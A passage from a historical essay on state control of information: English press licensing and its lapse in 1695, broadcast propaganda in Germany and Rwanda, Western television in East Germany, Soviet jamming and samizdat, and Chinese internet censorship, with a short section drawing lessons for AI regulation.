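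But *Areopagitica* defends only a limited freedom to publish. Milton would not have tolerated Catholicism, and he accepted that the authorities could suppress a harmful book after publication. In 1651 he served as licenser of a government newspaper. The pamphlet had no visible effect on Parliament, which kept licensing, and it gained its great reputation only later.

### The Act of 1662

After the monarchy returned in 1660, Charles II told the Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been a major cause of the rebellion. The Licensing Act of 1662 largely copied the 1637 decree, but it lapsed unless Parliament renewed it. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) shows that the Act also reduced the Company's role in searches, which royal messengers could now carry out too.

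Roger L'Estrange, who became Surveyor of the Press in 1663, had argued that printers and booksellers were the main offenders. His argument had some merit, since a seditious book could sell very well. In October 1663 he led a night raid that caught John Twyn printing a book that justified rebellion against the king. Twyn was hanged, drawn and quartered under the law of treason, not the Licensing Act, which carried no such penalty.

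The Act lapsed in 1679, while Parliament was arguing over whether to bar Charles II's Catholic brother, James, from the throne. Pamphlets multiplied again, but this time there was no civil war. Charles banned unlicensed newspapers by proclamation and prosecuted his critics, and James became king in 1685.

James's first Parliament revived the Act, and it was still in force in 1688, when William of Orange invaded from the Netherlands with tens of thousands of copies of a manifesto printed there. James fled, though the desertion of his officers mattered more than the manifesto. Still, both English revolutions of the seventeenth century began under press licensing.

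### Why licensing ended in 1695

When the Act came up for renewal in 1693, the philosopher John Locke wrote to his friend Edward Clarke, a member of the Commons, to complain about the price of books. The Company claimed exclusive rights to most of the ancient Latin authors and used those rights to keep out better foreign editions. *When the Law Advances Access to Learning* (Willinsky, 2017) recounts Locke's story of an improved edition of Cicero, which the Company seized, held for a long time and then let booksellers sell at 6s. 8d. a copy. Parliament renewed the Act, but only for two years.

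In 1694 Locke wrote Clarke a memorandum against any further renewal. It objects to censorship in principle, comparing licensing to "gagging a man for fear he should talk heresy or sedition". Locke thought it enough for a book to name its printer or author, who could then answer for it in court. But most of his anger was at the "lazy ignorant Company of Stationers". He called it absurd for anyone to own the works of authors who had lived before printing, and suggested that rights bought from living authors should expire after perhaps 50 or 70 years.

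In February 1695 the Commons dropped the Act from a list of laws to renew, and the Lords put it back. Clarke then presented the Commons' objections. The first was that the Act had "in no wise answered the end for which it was made". The Commons added that the ordinary courts could punish treasonable and seditious writers, but its main concern was the harm to trade. Importers, for example, could not sell books until they were inspected, and wet books might rot in the meantime. The Lords gave way in April, and the Act expired in May.

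The historian J. P. Kenyon, cited by Deazley, judged that problems caused by the Company's control of the trade, "rather than any abstract love of freedom", persuaded the Commons to let press licensing lapse. Few members can have thought they were ending it for good. Clarke and Robert Harley had already drafted a replacement bill, which would have exempted books on science and the arts. That bill failed, as did several later ones.

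Printers had started three new newspapers in London by the end of 1695, without waiting to see what Parliament would do. Before that, the city's only newspaper was the official *London Gazette*. Presses opened in Bristol, Shrewsbury and Exeter within three years, and by the mid-1720s there were about two dozen provincial newspapers.

### What replaced licensing

After 1695 nobody needed the government's permission to print a book or newspaper, but several other controls limited what people could publish and afford to read.

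Prosecution after publication was the most frightening control. Seditious libel, the crime of publishing something that brought the government into contempt, was defined broadly, and truth was no defence. In 1703 Daniel Defoe stood in the pillory for a satire on the Church's treatment of Protestant dissenters. In 1719 the authorities hanged a teenager, John Matthews, under a recent treason law for printing a pamphlet that supported James II's exiled son.

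The second control was a stamp duty. From 1712 newspapers paid a halfpenny or a penny a copy, depending on size, plus a shilling for every advertisement. *The Spectator*, a popular daily, doubled its price to twopence and closed within months. The duty was a form of friction, since anyone could still publish but fewer people could afford to buy. Until 1725 some publishers avoided it by making their papers long enough to count as pamphlets. By 1815 Parliament had raised the duty to fourpence, which made legal newspapers too expensive for most workers. It did not abolish the duty until 1855.

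The copyright act of 1710, known as the Statute of Anne, replaced the Company's perpetual rights. It gave the author of a new book, or whoever bought the author's rights, the sole right to print it for 14 years, plus another 14 if the author was still alive. A printer who wanted to copy a book now needed the copyright owner's consent instead of a censor's. Willinsky sees Locke's influence in the time limit. The historian John Feather, whom Willinsky cites, argued in 1980 that the act kept a few London firms dominant in publishing. Booksellers kept claiming perpetual rights until the House of Lords ruled against them in 1774.

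Governments also paid for favourable coverage. A parliamentary committee found that Robert Walpole's government had spent about £50,000 on newspapers and writers in the ten years to 1741. Walpole did bring back licensing for plays in 1737, and it lasted until 1968. London had only a few theatres, so an official could read every new play, which was no longer possible with books and newspapers.

The regime survived this freer press. A new dynasty took the throne peacefully in 1714, and the risings of 1715 and 1745 on behalf of James's heirs both failed. This does not show that a free press made the state safer, since the state was also richer and better armed than in 1640. But it is evidence against Charles II's belief that liberty to print leads to rebellion.

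### Two arguments about AI

In *Understanding technology regulation through history*, Cinar (2025) argues that the English state supported printing until it felt threatened, then formed an alliance with the stationers that only political upheaval could break. In Cinar's account, economic power decided who influenced the rules. Cinar concludes that regulation needed a wide range of interest groups that could check one another if it was to prevent monopoly and censorship. In McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), Cinar compares the printers' influence with that of today's technology companies.

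The English record supports the warning better than the remedy. The charter and the decrees show what an alliance of state and industry can do when readers, authors and poorer printers have little say. But England never tried regulating the press with all these groups involved. Licensing ended because its critics could block a renewal, and nobody managed to agree on a replacement.

Wolfe's career also shows that bringing in another interested party can strengthen a monopoly. Once he had a share in the ABC, he became an officer of the Company and hunted book pirates himself. Locke was more useful to the public because he bought books and gained nothing from the monopoly. He had little economic power, and his influence came from having a friend on the right committee, which fits poorly with Cinar's emphasis on money. Cinar does say that the history reveals recurring patterns but does not prescribe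 solutions.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators panic about new technologies and write special rules that protect established firms and soon go out of date. English licensing protected established firms in this way. Dickinson would rather have judges apply general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, to AI. The Commons made almost the same argument in 1695 when it said that the ordinary courts could deal with sedition.

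The rest of the history fits this view less well. Treason and seditious libel were general offences that long predated the Licensing Act, and Twyn was executed for the first and Defoe pilloried for the second. A general law can restrict a technology very harshly if its terms are vague enough. The Statute of Anne, by contrast, was a special rule for printed books, and it became the model for modern copyright.

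Dickinson also calls licensing a "profound shift" provoked by the press, whereas Harvey shows that the authorities borrowed it from rules for manuscripts. Harvey therefore draws nearly the opposite lesson, that lawmakers should study how a new technology works and design rules to suit it.

The English evidence cannot show whether punishment after the fact would be enough for AI. The Commons could leave seditious authors to the courts because the state would usually survive what they published and could then try them. The case for reviewing AI models before release, as the US government has begun to do, depends on whether a model could do harm that a later trial could not remedy.

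## Radio, television and copying machines under state control

Broadcasting is easy to control because it has few outlets, as the London stage did in Walpole's time. A few powerful transmitters can serve a whole country, and they are expensive and easy to find. Two stations on the same frequency in the same area drown each other out, so somebody has to decide who may use each frequency, and almost everywhere the government took on that job. Listeners cannot reply, and they cannot tell from the radio how many neighbours are listening or what they think of the programme.

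State control of broadcasting is weakest against foreign stations. Medium-wave radio travels hundreds of kilometres after dark, and shortwave radio reflects off the upper atmosphere and can cross continents. A government that wants to keep foreign stations out has to control the receivers or jam the signal. In September 1939 Nazi Germany made it a crime to listen to foreign stations, and courts could impose the death penalty for spreading what those stations broadcast. The Soviet Union wired millions of homes to loudspeakers that carried only official programmes.

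Television and FM radio signals travel in roughly straight lines, so hills block them. Researchers can therefore compare similar towns that receive different broadcasts only because one lies behind a ridge. This makes the evidence about broadcasting better than the evidence about printing, though people still dispute it.

### German radio before and after 1933

The German government supervised radio from the time it began in 1923. The governments of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that Hitler destroyed, kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air until 1932. That summer the chancellor, Franz von Papen, brought the regional broadcasting companies under full state control. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, five weeks before an election, and took over the whole broadcasting system.

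Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, studied how radio affected support for the Nazis, first under the Weimar government and then under Nazi control. They compared places with good and poor reception, based on predicted signal strength, and used local subscription figures to check that a stronger signal meant more listeners. After the Weimar government introduced political news that favoured it, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could hear the radio. The Nazis' own broadcasts reversed this effect during the campaign of early 1933. Radio later helped the party recruit members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

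Pro-government radio slowed the Nazis' rise but did not come close to stopping it. Their share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, and only about a quarter of households had a radio. The 1933 election was far from free, since the police and Nazi stormtroopers were attacking the left. This violence would distort the comparison between areas with better and worse radio reception only if it was worse where reception was better.

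The later Nazi radio propaganda worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, but where anti-Semitism had historically been weak, the broadcasts made people less likely to act against Jews. The propaganda seems to have encouraged people who already hated Jews more than it created new hatred.

Papen's reform is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants a trustworthy government to control a powerful technology. The system had helped the republic's defenders modestly, but Hitler gained control of it as soon as he took office.

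### West German television in East Germany

East Germany could not keep West German television out. In 1961, after the Berlin Wall went up, communist youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials that pointed west, but the campaign was so unpopular that it soon ended. By the 1980s, 85–90% of East Germans regularly watched West German programmes. The main exception was the district around Dresden, in the south-east, which other East Germans called the "valley of the clueless". It was too far from the transmitters, and hills blocked the signal.

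Many scholars assumed that West German television had weakened the East German regime. Kern and Hainmueller (*Opium for the Masses*, 2009) tested this idea with a once-secret survey from the winter of 1988–89, less than a year before the Wall fell. A state institute had questioned 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, who put anonymous questionnaires into a sealed urn.

| How often respondents watched West German television | Dresden district | Seven other districts |
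|---|---|---|
| Daily | 5% | 65% |
| Several times a week | 9% | 26% |
| Once a week or less | 16% | 5% |
| Never | 64% | 2% |
| No answer | 6% | 1% |

Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers shows almost no difference in support for the regime. But people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch, which would hide any calming effect. Kern and Hainmueller therefore used the place where people lived as an instrument, much as the study of Protestant cities used distance from Mainz:

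effect of watching = (average support elsewhere − average support in Dresden) ÷ (share of viewers elsewhere − share of viewers in Dresden).

Among people who answered, about 98% of respondents outside Dresden watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 32% in Dresden, a difference of 0.66 as a proportion. Another question asked how closely people felt attached to East Germany, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average answer was about 0.14 points higher outside Dresden. Dividing 0.14 by 0.66 gives an estimated effect of watching of roughly 0.2 points.

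Watching West German television therefore made people slightly more supportive of the communist regime. After adjusting for age, sex, parents' occupations and other factors, the effect on three such questions was between 0.19 and 0.26 points on a 1-to-4 scale. Kern and Hainmueller describe this as an increase of 11% to 15%, but on the scale in their tables it is about 7% to 9%, because the percentage depends on the number at which the scale starts.

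The method works only if Dresden was otherwise like the rest of the country. Living conditions there were similar in 1988, as was the communist vote in 1946, before television arrived. East Germans moved to another county only about once in 64 years, so they are unlikely to have chosen where to live by reception. A 1984 survey gave similar results, even when Kern and Hainmueller replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a north-eastern town that also had poor reception.

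They attribute this to escapism. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and people mostly watched western television for entertainment. Viewers were more satisfied with their leisure than non-viewers, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Reports of western crime and unemployment may also have put some viewers off capitalism, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Applications to emigrate fit the same pattern, and they are stronger evidence than a survey because applicants risked losing their jobs. Dresden had 16.4 applications per 1,000 residents in 1988, more than twice the average for the eight districts. Within the Dresden district, counties with no western television had about twice as many as counties with full or partial reception. Residents of one town, Weissenberg, had illegally put up a satellite dish, and local officials reported that every applicant there had since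 withdrawn. The officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate. In August 1988 the country's leaders legalised almost all private dishes.

#### The protests of 1989

People who felt more content in February could still revolt in October, so the survey cannot show what effect television had during the revolution itself. *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television on protest* (Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, 2015) studied the protests themselves. As the three explain in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015), they mapped 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990, using police and secret police records, which are less likely than newspapers to miss protests in places without journalists. Counties with West German television were neither more nor less likely to have protests than similar counties without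 it.

News also travelled by telephone and train, so people in Dresden could hear about a demonstration in Leipzig without a television signal. The comparison would miss the effect of news that spread this way, although the result held when the researchers allowed for protest spreading between counties. People in Dresden certainly didn't wait for television before they protested. Thousands clashed with police at the city's main station in early October, when trains carrying refugees to the West passed through.

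Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff found a similar result for the East German workers' revolt of June 1953. In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, they found no evidence that protest spread further where the signal from RIAS, an American-run radio station in Berlin, was stronger. Both sides in the Cold War attributed the revolt's spread to RIAS, but the researchers think social ties probably mattered more.

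Personal contact with West Germans does seem to have encouraged protest in East Germany. Stegmann (2018) studied a 1972 agreement that made it easier for West Germans to visit some East German districts than others. The more open districts received more visits and had more protest during the transition to democracy. Visiting relatives could answer questions and bring goods such as coffee, and their families were more likely to trust them than a newsreader.

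Western television could still hurt the regime when state media told obvious lies. *Sometimes Less Is More* (2019) found that a heavy campaign of false news in 1989 turned people against the regime if they could check the stories on West German television. This was backlash in the strict sense, and it required both the false news and an outside source to check it against. The result fits the earlier finding, because Western television could entertain people in quiet years and expose the government in a crisis.

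### Hate radio in Rwanda

On 6 April 1994 somebody shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Extremists from the country's Hutu majority seized the government within days and set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Soldiers, militias and ordinary villagers killed at least 500,000 Tutsis before Tutsi-led rebels defeated the extremists in July.

Hutu hardliners had founded a radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the year before, and its music, gossip and phone-ins soon made it the country's most popular station. Though officially private, it was in effect the new government's station after the coup. Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches, urged Hutus to kill them in supposed self-defence, and made clear that the authorities would not punish the killers.

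Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence the station caused. Using the location and power of RTLM's two transmitters and a detailed map of the hills, he predicted what share of each village could receive it. He then compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district:

log(number of participants) = β × (share of the village with reception) + adjustments for the village and its commune.

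The adjustments included the village's altitude and its distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal. The number of participants in the genocide came from later prosecutions in local courts. The sample covered 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

A 23-percentage-point increase in reception, or one standard deviation, was associated with 12–13% more participants in the violence. If this relationship holds over the full range, a village with complete reception would have had about two-thirds more participants than one with none. The much less extreme state station, Radio Rwanda, had no such effect, so a radio signal alone was not enough to cause violence.

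Militia violence also rose when neighbouring villages had reception, probably because the broadcasts persuaded some local leaders, who then recruited people face to face. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 participants to the station, roughly 10% of all participants. He gave separate figures for the militias, and the figure below for other individuals is the remainder.

| Kind of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to reception in their own village | Attributed to reception in nearby villages |
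|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,000 | 6,000 | 16,000 |
| Individual | 432,000 | About 29,000 | No effect found |

The calculation counts participants, not deaths, and leaves out any effect RTLM had on the whole country at once. For example, comparing villages would not reveal whether the broadcasts helped the coup's leaders hold their supporters together.

#### The objections

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. He points out that the killing was nationwide, but RTLM probably could not reach much of the country, and violence started early in many places outside its likely range. The international court that tried RTLM's founders listed only about ten cases in which the station named people or places that were then attacked. Even twenty times as many cases would explain only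 a tiny part of the killing.

Straus also interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators, and most said that local people had mobilised them. He concluded that radio had a "marginal but real" effect, and *Rethinking Rwanda's "Radio Machete"* (2019), a later version of his study, reaches much the same conclusion. An estimate of 10% is roughly consistent with this.

The sources disagree about the power of the transmitters. Yanagizawa-Drott says the one on Mount Muhe, in the west, had 1,000 watts, ten times as much as the one in Kigali, the capital. A Rwandan technician whose testimony Straus cites said the Kigali transmitter had 100 watts and the one on the mountain was weaker. If the technician was right, Yanagizawa-Drott's map shows reception in places that had little or none.

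Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception at home is a poor measure of listening. About 34% of households owned a radio, but the map shows reception for only about 20% of the population. People probably carried radios up to their fields, where reception was better, or gathered to listen together. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop, then climbed down to tell a crowd what he had heard. Danning also found that the statistical model predicted participation in the genocide just as well without the reception figures.

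The first point is less damaging than it looks, because if many people in villages supposedly without reception heard the broadcasts, the comparison would normally understate the effect of radio. The failure to improve prediction is more worrying, although a real but modest effect can be hard to detect in such rough data.

Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) challenge the 10% figure more directly in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, using what they consider better measures of both coverage and participation. They found that killing was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage, but that these areas did not have significantly more participants overall. They suggest that the broadcasts helped create a critical mass of people willing to start, after which the violence spread by other means, much as in Granovetter's threshold model.

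RTLM probably sped up the genocide in some places and led some additional people to kill, but the organisers had an army, militias and local officials, and would have killed on a vast scale without it. The case also shows the limits of leaving control of radio to a government, because after the coup the people with the authority to close the station were directing the genocide.

Outsiders could have jammed RTLM. The commander of the UN force asked for help with this, but in May 1994 the Pentagon advised against it as expensive and ineffective. It estimated that a suitable aircraft would cost about $8,500 per flight hour. At that rate, a hundred days of continuous flying would have cost about $20 million, a small sum for even a slight reduction in the killing. But jamming that began in May would have come too late for most of the victims, who were already dead.

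### Jamming

A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequency as an unwanted station. The Soviet Union began jamming western radio on a large scale in 1948. A September 1986 memorandum to the Communist Party's leaders describes the system near its end. Thirteen long-range centres covered about 30% of the country, and local stations in 81 cities had a range of about 30 kilometres. Together they covered areas where 100 to 130 million people lived, fewer than half the population, and even there the jamming worked unevenly. City-dwellers often avoided it by listening at their country cottages.

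Soviet factories also left the shortest wavelengths off radios sold in the country, so that listeners could not receive some foreign stations. But citizens in remote regions needed shortwave radios to hear Moscow, as the government wanted, and these radios could pick up foreign stations too.

The Soviet government mostly stopped jamming the BBC and Voice of America in 1963, but began again in 1968 when it invaded Czechoslovakia. It stopped once more in 1973, then resumed in 1980 during the strikes in Poland. The government clearly thought jamming mattered most in a crisis. Radio Liberty, an American station that broadcast Soviet news to Soviet listeners, was jammed without a break until November 1988.

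Eugene Parta's *Discovering the Hidden Listener* (2007) estimates that about a quarter of Soviet adults heard western radio in a typical week. The estimate comes from interviews with Soviet citizens whom the authorities had allowed to travel abroad, who were not representative of the population. Jamming made western radio much harder to hear but did not block it completely.

### Typewriters, photocopiers and samizdat

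Private copying was a different problem because anyone with a typewriter could do it at home. *Samizdat*, Russian for "self-published", meant texts that people in the Soviet bloc copied and passed on without permission. A typist layered several sheets of thin paper with carbon paper and struck the keys hard, but the last copy was still barely legible. In April 1968 the poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya typed seven copies of the first issue of the *Chronicle of Current Events*, a bulletin of arrests and trials. Readers retyped it, passed it on, and sent news back along the same chain.

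How far a text spread depended on how many readers retyped it. If each typing produces seven copies, and one copy in five reaches someone who types seven more, each round produces 7 × 1/5 = 1.4 times as many copies as the one before, and six rounds produce about 114 copies in total. If fear reduces the share to one in ten, each round is 0.7 times the size of the last, and the total never exceeds 7 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 23.

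The police could therefore sometimes stop a text from spreading by frightening enough typists, without finding every copy. In 1972 the KGB, the Soviet secret police, threatened to arrest people for every new issue of the *Chronicle*, and none appeared until May 1974.

Soviet institutions kept their photocopiers in locked rooms and recorded who copied what. If each machine made a hundred copies of a text, the text would keep spreading even if only one copy in fifty reached someone else with a machine. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Vladimir Fridkin built an early Soviet photocopier in Moscow in the 1950s. His colleagues loved it, but the KGB had it dismantled because someone might use it to copy forbidden texts. The authorities did not relax the rules on copiers until 1989.

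Romania had the strictest controls. A decree of March 1983 required private owners of typewriters to get police permission and to provide a sample of the machine's type every year. Typewriters have small defects that show on the page, so the police could compare an anonymous leaflet with the samples on file. They could refuse permission to anyone they considered a danger to the state, and owners were not allowed to lend their machines. Private citizens could not own photocopiers.

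Registration didn't work on typewriters the police didn't know about. Carmen Bugan's memoir *Burying the Typewriter* (2012) describes how her parents typed leaflets against the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, on a typewriter they hid in the garden. Still, Romania had very little samizdat compared with Poland or Czechoslovakia. The decree probably contributed, but so did a brutal secret police that was already strong before 1983.

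#### How far the copies reached

Even a popular samizdat text, copied by typewriter, might reach only some thousands of people, mostly educated and in large cities, at a time when *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed about ten million copies a day. Travellers and diplomats smuggled samizdat out of the country, and Radio Liberty read it back to Soviet listeners, sometimes slowly enough for them to write it down. These broadcasts could bring a text that existed in a few dozen typed copies to far more people than the copies alone could reach.

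Poland's underground press was much larger because it used duplicators and printing presses, some of them smuggled from the West. In the 1980s, *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, a weekly linked to the banned trade union Solidarity, printed up to 80,000 copies an issue.

Seizing a text could also prompt its publication. Alexander Solzhenitsyn was holding back *The Gulag Archipelago*, a history of the Soviet prison camps, to protect the former prisoners who had helped with it. In August 1973 the KGB interrogated one of his typists and found a copy. Waiting could no longer protect the former prisoners, so he told his publisher in Paris to go ahead, and the book appeared that December.

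### What the controls cost

Jamming was cheap for a superpower. According to the 1986 memorandum, the transmitters had a total power of about 40 megawatts. If they had all run day and night, they would have put out about 350 gigawatt-hours a year, or about 0.02% of Soviet electricity production. Even if the equipment drew two or three times as much power as it transmitted, the Soviet Union could afford the electricity, staff and buildings.

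The restrictions on copying probably did more harm, but nobody has measured how much. An engineer who wanted to give a colleague a copy of one page of a report might have to get a signature and wait for the person with the key. Across all factories and laboratories, such delays must have wasted a great deal of time. The government's fear of photocopiers also left it poorly prepared to put a computer and printer on every desk. The authorities tried to limit the damage by supplying institutes with reprints of western scientific journals, sometimes with pages removed.

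Scott Shane's *Dismantling Utopia* (1994) gives information a central role in the Soviet collapse. In Shane's account, secrecy crippled the economy, so the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed it, and people then learned things that destroyed their faith in the system. This loss of faith is easier to document than the economic damage from secrecy. The Soviet economy also suffered from central planning, enormous military spending and, after 1985, low oil prices, and it would probably have been in serious trouble even without controls on information.

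### Whether control brought these regimes down

The communist governments of eastern Europe controlled information to very different degrees. Poland had a huge underground press, most East Germans watched western television every evening, and Romanians needed police permission to own a typewriter. Yet by December 1989 communist rule had collapsed or was clearly ending in all three, and in Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Differences in censorship explain this less well than a cause the countries shared, most obviously that Gorbachev would no longer send troops to save their governments.

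The regimes fell despite their controls, but that doesn't show that they fell because of them. The Soviet leadership stopped jamming foreign broadcasts in 1988 and abolished most censorship in 1990, and the state broke up in 1991. This timing suggests that the controls may have helped hold the state together, though economic failure could have led to both the reforms and the collapse.

Some evidence besides the false news of 1989 suggests that repression made things worse for these governments. Steinert and Dworschak (2022) use East German data from 1984 to 1989 in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization* to argue that jailing dissidents encouraged protest, partly because prisoners met one another and came out with the standing to lead. But this protest was a reaction to imprisonment, and a state can restrict photocopiers without jailing its critics. Secrecy about the Chernobyl nuclear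 accident in April 1986 also did lasting harm to the Soviet government's reputation. Many citizens first heard about the accident from foreign radio. Gorbachev later suggested that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse, but he had good reason to prefer that explanation to one that blamed his own reforms.

In Romania, Nicolae Ceaușescu's control of television worked against him. On 21 December 1989, after troops had shot protesters in Timișoara, he called a mass rally in Bucharest and had state television show it live. The crowd began to jeer, and viewers across the country saw him falter before the picture cut out. Because there was almost nothing else to watch, a great many Romanians learned at the same moment that others were willing to defy him. He fled the next day, and his opponents took over the television station. They broadcast false reports of terrorist attacks,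 adding to a panic in which soldiers and civilians fired on one another. About 1,100 people died in the revolution, most of them after Ceaușescu fled.

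## Internet filtering in China and shutdowns elsewhere

An ordinary phone can do the work of a foreign radio, a photocopier and a television camera, which the communist governments of Europe could control separately. A government that fears what people will do with their phones can filter the internet or switch it off. Filtering takes a large permanent staff but annoys few people. In China, most people can still reach nearly everything they use every day, and they may never have looked for the sites that are blocked. A shutdown takes little more than an order to the telephone companies, but everyone notices it within minutes. Egypt in 2011 and Iran in 2026 cut off almost everyone at once.

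### How China filters the internet

Since 2003, China has checked traffic from abroad with a system called the Great Firewall. When someone enters the name of a blocked site, their computer looks up the site's numerical address, and the firewall can send a false address before the real one arrives. If the computer already has the right address, the firewall can discard the data or send a forged signal that ends the connection. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports that in the mid-2010s the firewall blocked 161 of the world's 1,000 busiest websites, including Google, Facebook and Twitter, and nine of the 20 busiest news sites.

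Inside China, the government controls content through the companies that run the platforms, which it can fine or close if they leave forbidden posts up. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, found that a single site might employ up to 1,000 censors. Software rejects posts with banned words, but users get round it with puns. For example, they mock the official slogan of a "harmonious society" by writing "river crab", which sounds similar in Chinese. Human censors then read the posts that the software lets through, and they usually recognise the puns.

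China's arrangement with its internet platforms resembles the English Crown's bargain with the Stationers' Company. The platforms do most of the searching for banned material, and the firewall keeps out their strongest foreign competitors. Users also have acceptable substitutes for blocked sites, such as Weibo, which is much like Twitter.

Other measures concern the people who post. Since 2017, national law has required platforms to verify users' identities, usually through a phone number linked to an identity card. The state also employs people to post on its behalf. Critics call them the "fifty cent party", after the fee they supposedly earn for each post. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) used leaked emails from one district's propaganda office to estimate that these posters write about 448 million posts a year across China. Nearly all the posters they could identify were government employees,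 who mostly praised the country or changed the subject instead of arguing with critics.

Roberts divides these methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear is the threat of punishment, and it works only on people who know about it. Because visible censorship causes resentment, China mostly reserves fear for journalists, activists and people with large followings. In 2013 its highest court ruled that someone who posted a defamatory falsehood could go to prison for up to three years if 500 people shared it or 5,000 viewed it. Friction, which includes the firewall and most deletions, is for everybody else. Flooding means publishing so much other material that few people see the criticism, and it leaves no gap for readers to notice.

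### What the censors delete

King and colleagues worked out the censors' priorities by copying posts before anyone could delete them. In the first half of 2011, their software collected posts from 1,382 Chinese sites, then checked repeatedly for deletions. Censors removed about 13% of the posts overall, usually within a day. The topic made a fairly small difference. Censors deleted 24% of posts on the most politically sensitive topics, such as the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and 16% on the least sensitive, such as a popular video game.

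The researchers then found 87 sudden bursts of discussion, identified the event behind each and calculated

censorship magnitude = % of posts deleted during the burst − % deleted at other times.

The average was 27 percentage points for events with "collective action potential", which included protests and news about people who had organised them before. It was −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. Censors also deleted a lot of pornography and criticism of themselves.

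Some of the deleted posts did not criticise the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, and censors removed posts about the rumour. A local site deleted every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner backed by the central government, probably because Chen had a record of organising people. Posts that harshly attacked the state and its leaders were no more likely to be deleted than other posts.

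In 2014 the same team tested this experimentally by opening accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitting posts on randomly chosen subjects. Posts about collective action, whether they supported or opposed the government, were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than other posts.

Censoring news of crowds while tolerating lone complaints broadly fits the theories of Granovetter and Kuran, since only news of a crowd shows readers how many others agree with them. Tolerating complaints also lets leaders see which local officials people hate.

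*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts this account with research suggesting that the party bans news that threatens its legitimacy. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that the government had invited much of the surviving criticism through official consultations. King and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses posts that software blocked or that people were too frightened to write. Their findings describe 2011, before Xi Jinping took power, and censors have since become much less tolerant of criticism of the top leadership.

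### Free access for students in Beijing

If friction keeps people away from forbidden sites, they should visit those sites once it is removed. Chen and Yang tested this with students at two Beijing universities. They surveyed 1,807 students in November 2015 and set aside 331 who already had a tool for getting round the firewall. They then randomly chose two-thirds of the other 1,476 to receive a free 18-month subscription to a fast tool that normally cost $25 a month.

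Only 53% of the students who received the tool and nothing else activated it. By comparison, 86% of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated the account within a week. Fewer than 5% of the active users of the tool regularly read foreign news.

Some students also received four months of encouragement to visit blocked news sites. For the first two months, newsletters introduced them to the sites but had almost no effect on what they read. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 for each of four quizzes by finding the answers on the Chinese-language site of the *New York Times*. While the quizzes ran, those who also had the tool spent 5.6 minutes a week on the newspaper's site. After the payments stopped, they spent 4.4 more minutes a week there than students who had received only the tool.

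This small amount of reading changed their opinions. According to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, they trusted the government 21.3% less than students without access did and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of them paid to keep it.

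Yang told the American Economic Association that people who want to counter censorship "need to tell people where to look", but the newsletters had done that and few students looked until somebody paid them. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated the value of foreign news and discovered it only by reading it.

Fear might also explain the low take-up, since the students knew that the tool logged their browsing. Chen and Yang doubt this, partly because 77% of the men and 62% of the women used it at least once to look at pornography. But a student could reasonably think that the police cared more about politics. The experiment also left out the 331 students who were keen enough to have already bought a tool.

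News did not spread far from the students who read it. If a student learned of a censored event this way, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. At that rate, a hundred readers with three roommates each would inform about 38 people. Even if each newly informed person had three new people to tell, and the news kept spreading at the same rate indefinitely, the total would reach only about 62. The true figure is higher because students also tell people outside their rooms. Still, Chen and Yang calculate that giving many more students free access would not inform the majority, while giving every student both the tool and the encouragement would inform the majority.

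### The sudden block of Instagram

On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, China blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram without warning, probably to keep pictures of police firing tear gas at the protesters from reaching the mainland. The block nearly halved Instagram's use there. In a sample of posts tagged with a location in mainland China, the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376.

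The 53% who remained needed a VPN, and many of them seem to have installed one that day. VPN Express, an iPhone app, rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth in China's download rankings. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people bypassed the firewall to keep using Instagram. The estimate is rough because it depends on guesses about how many users post and how many tag their location.

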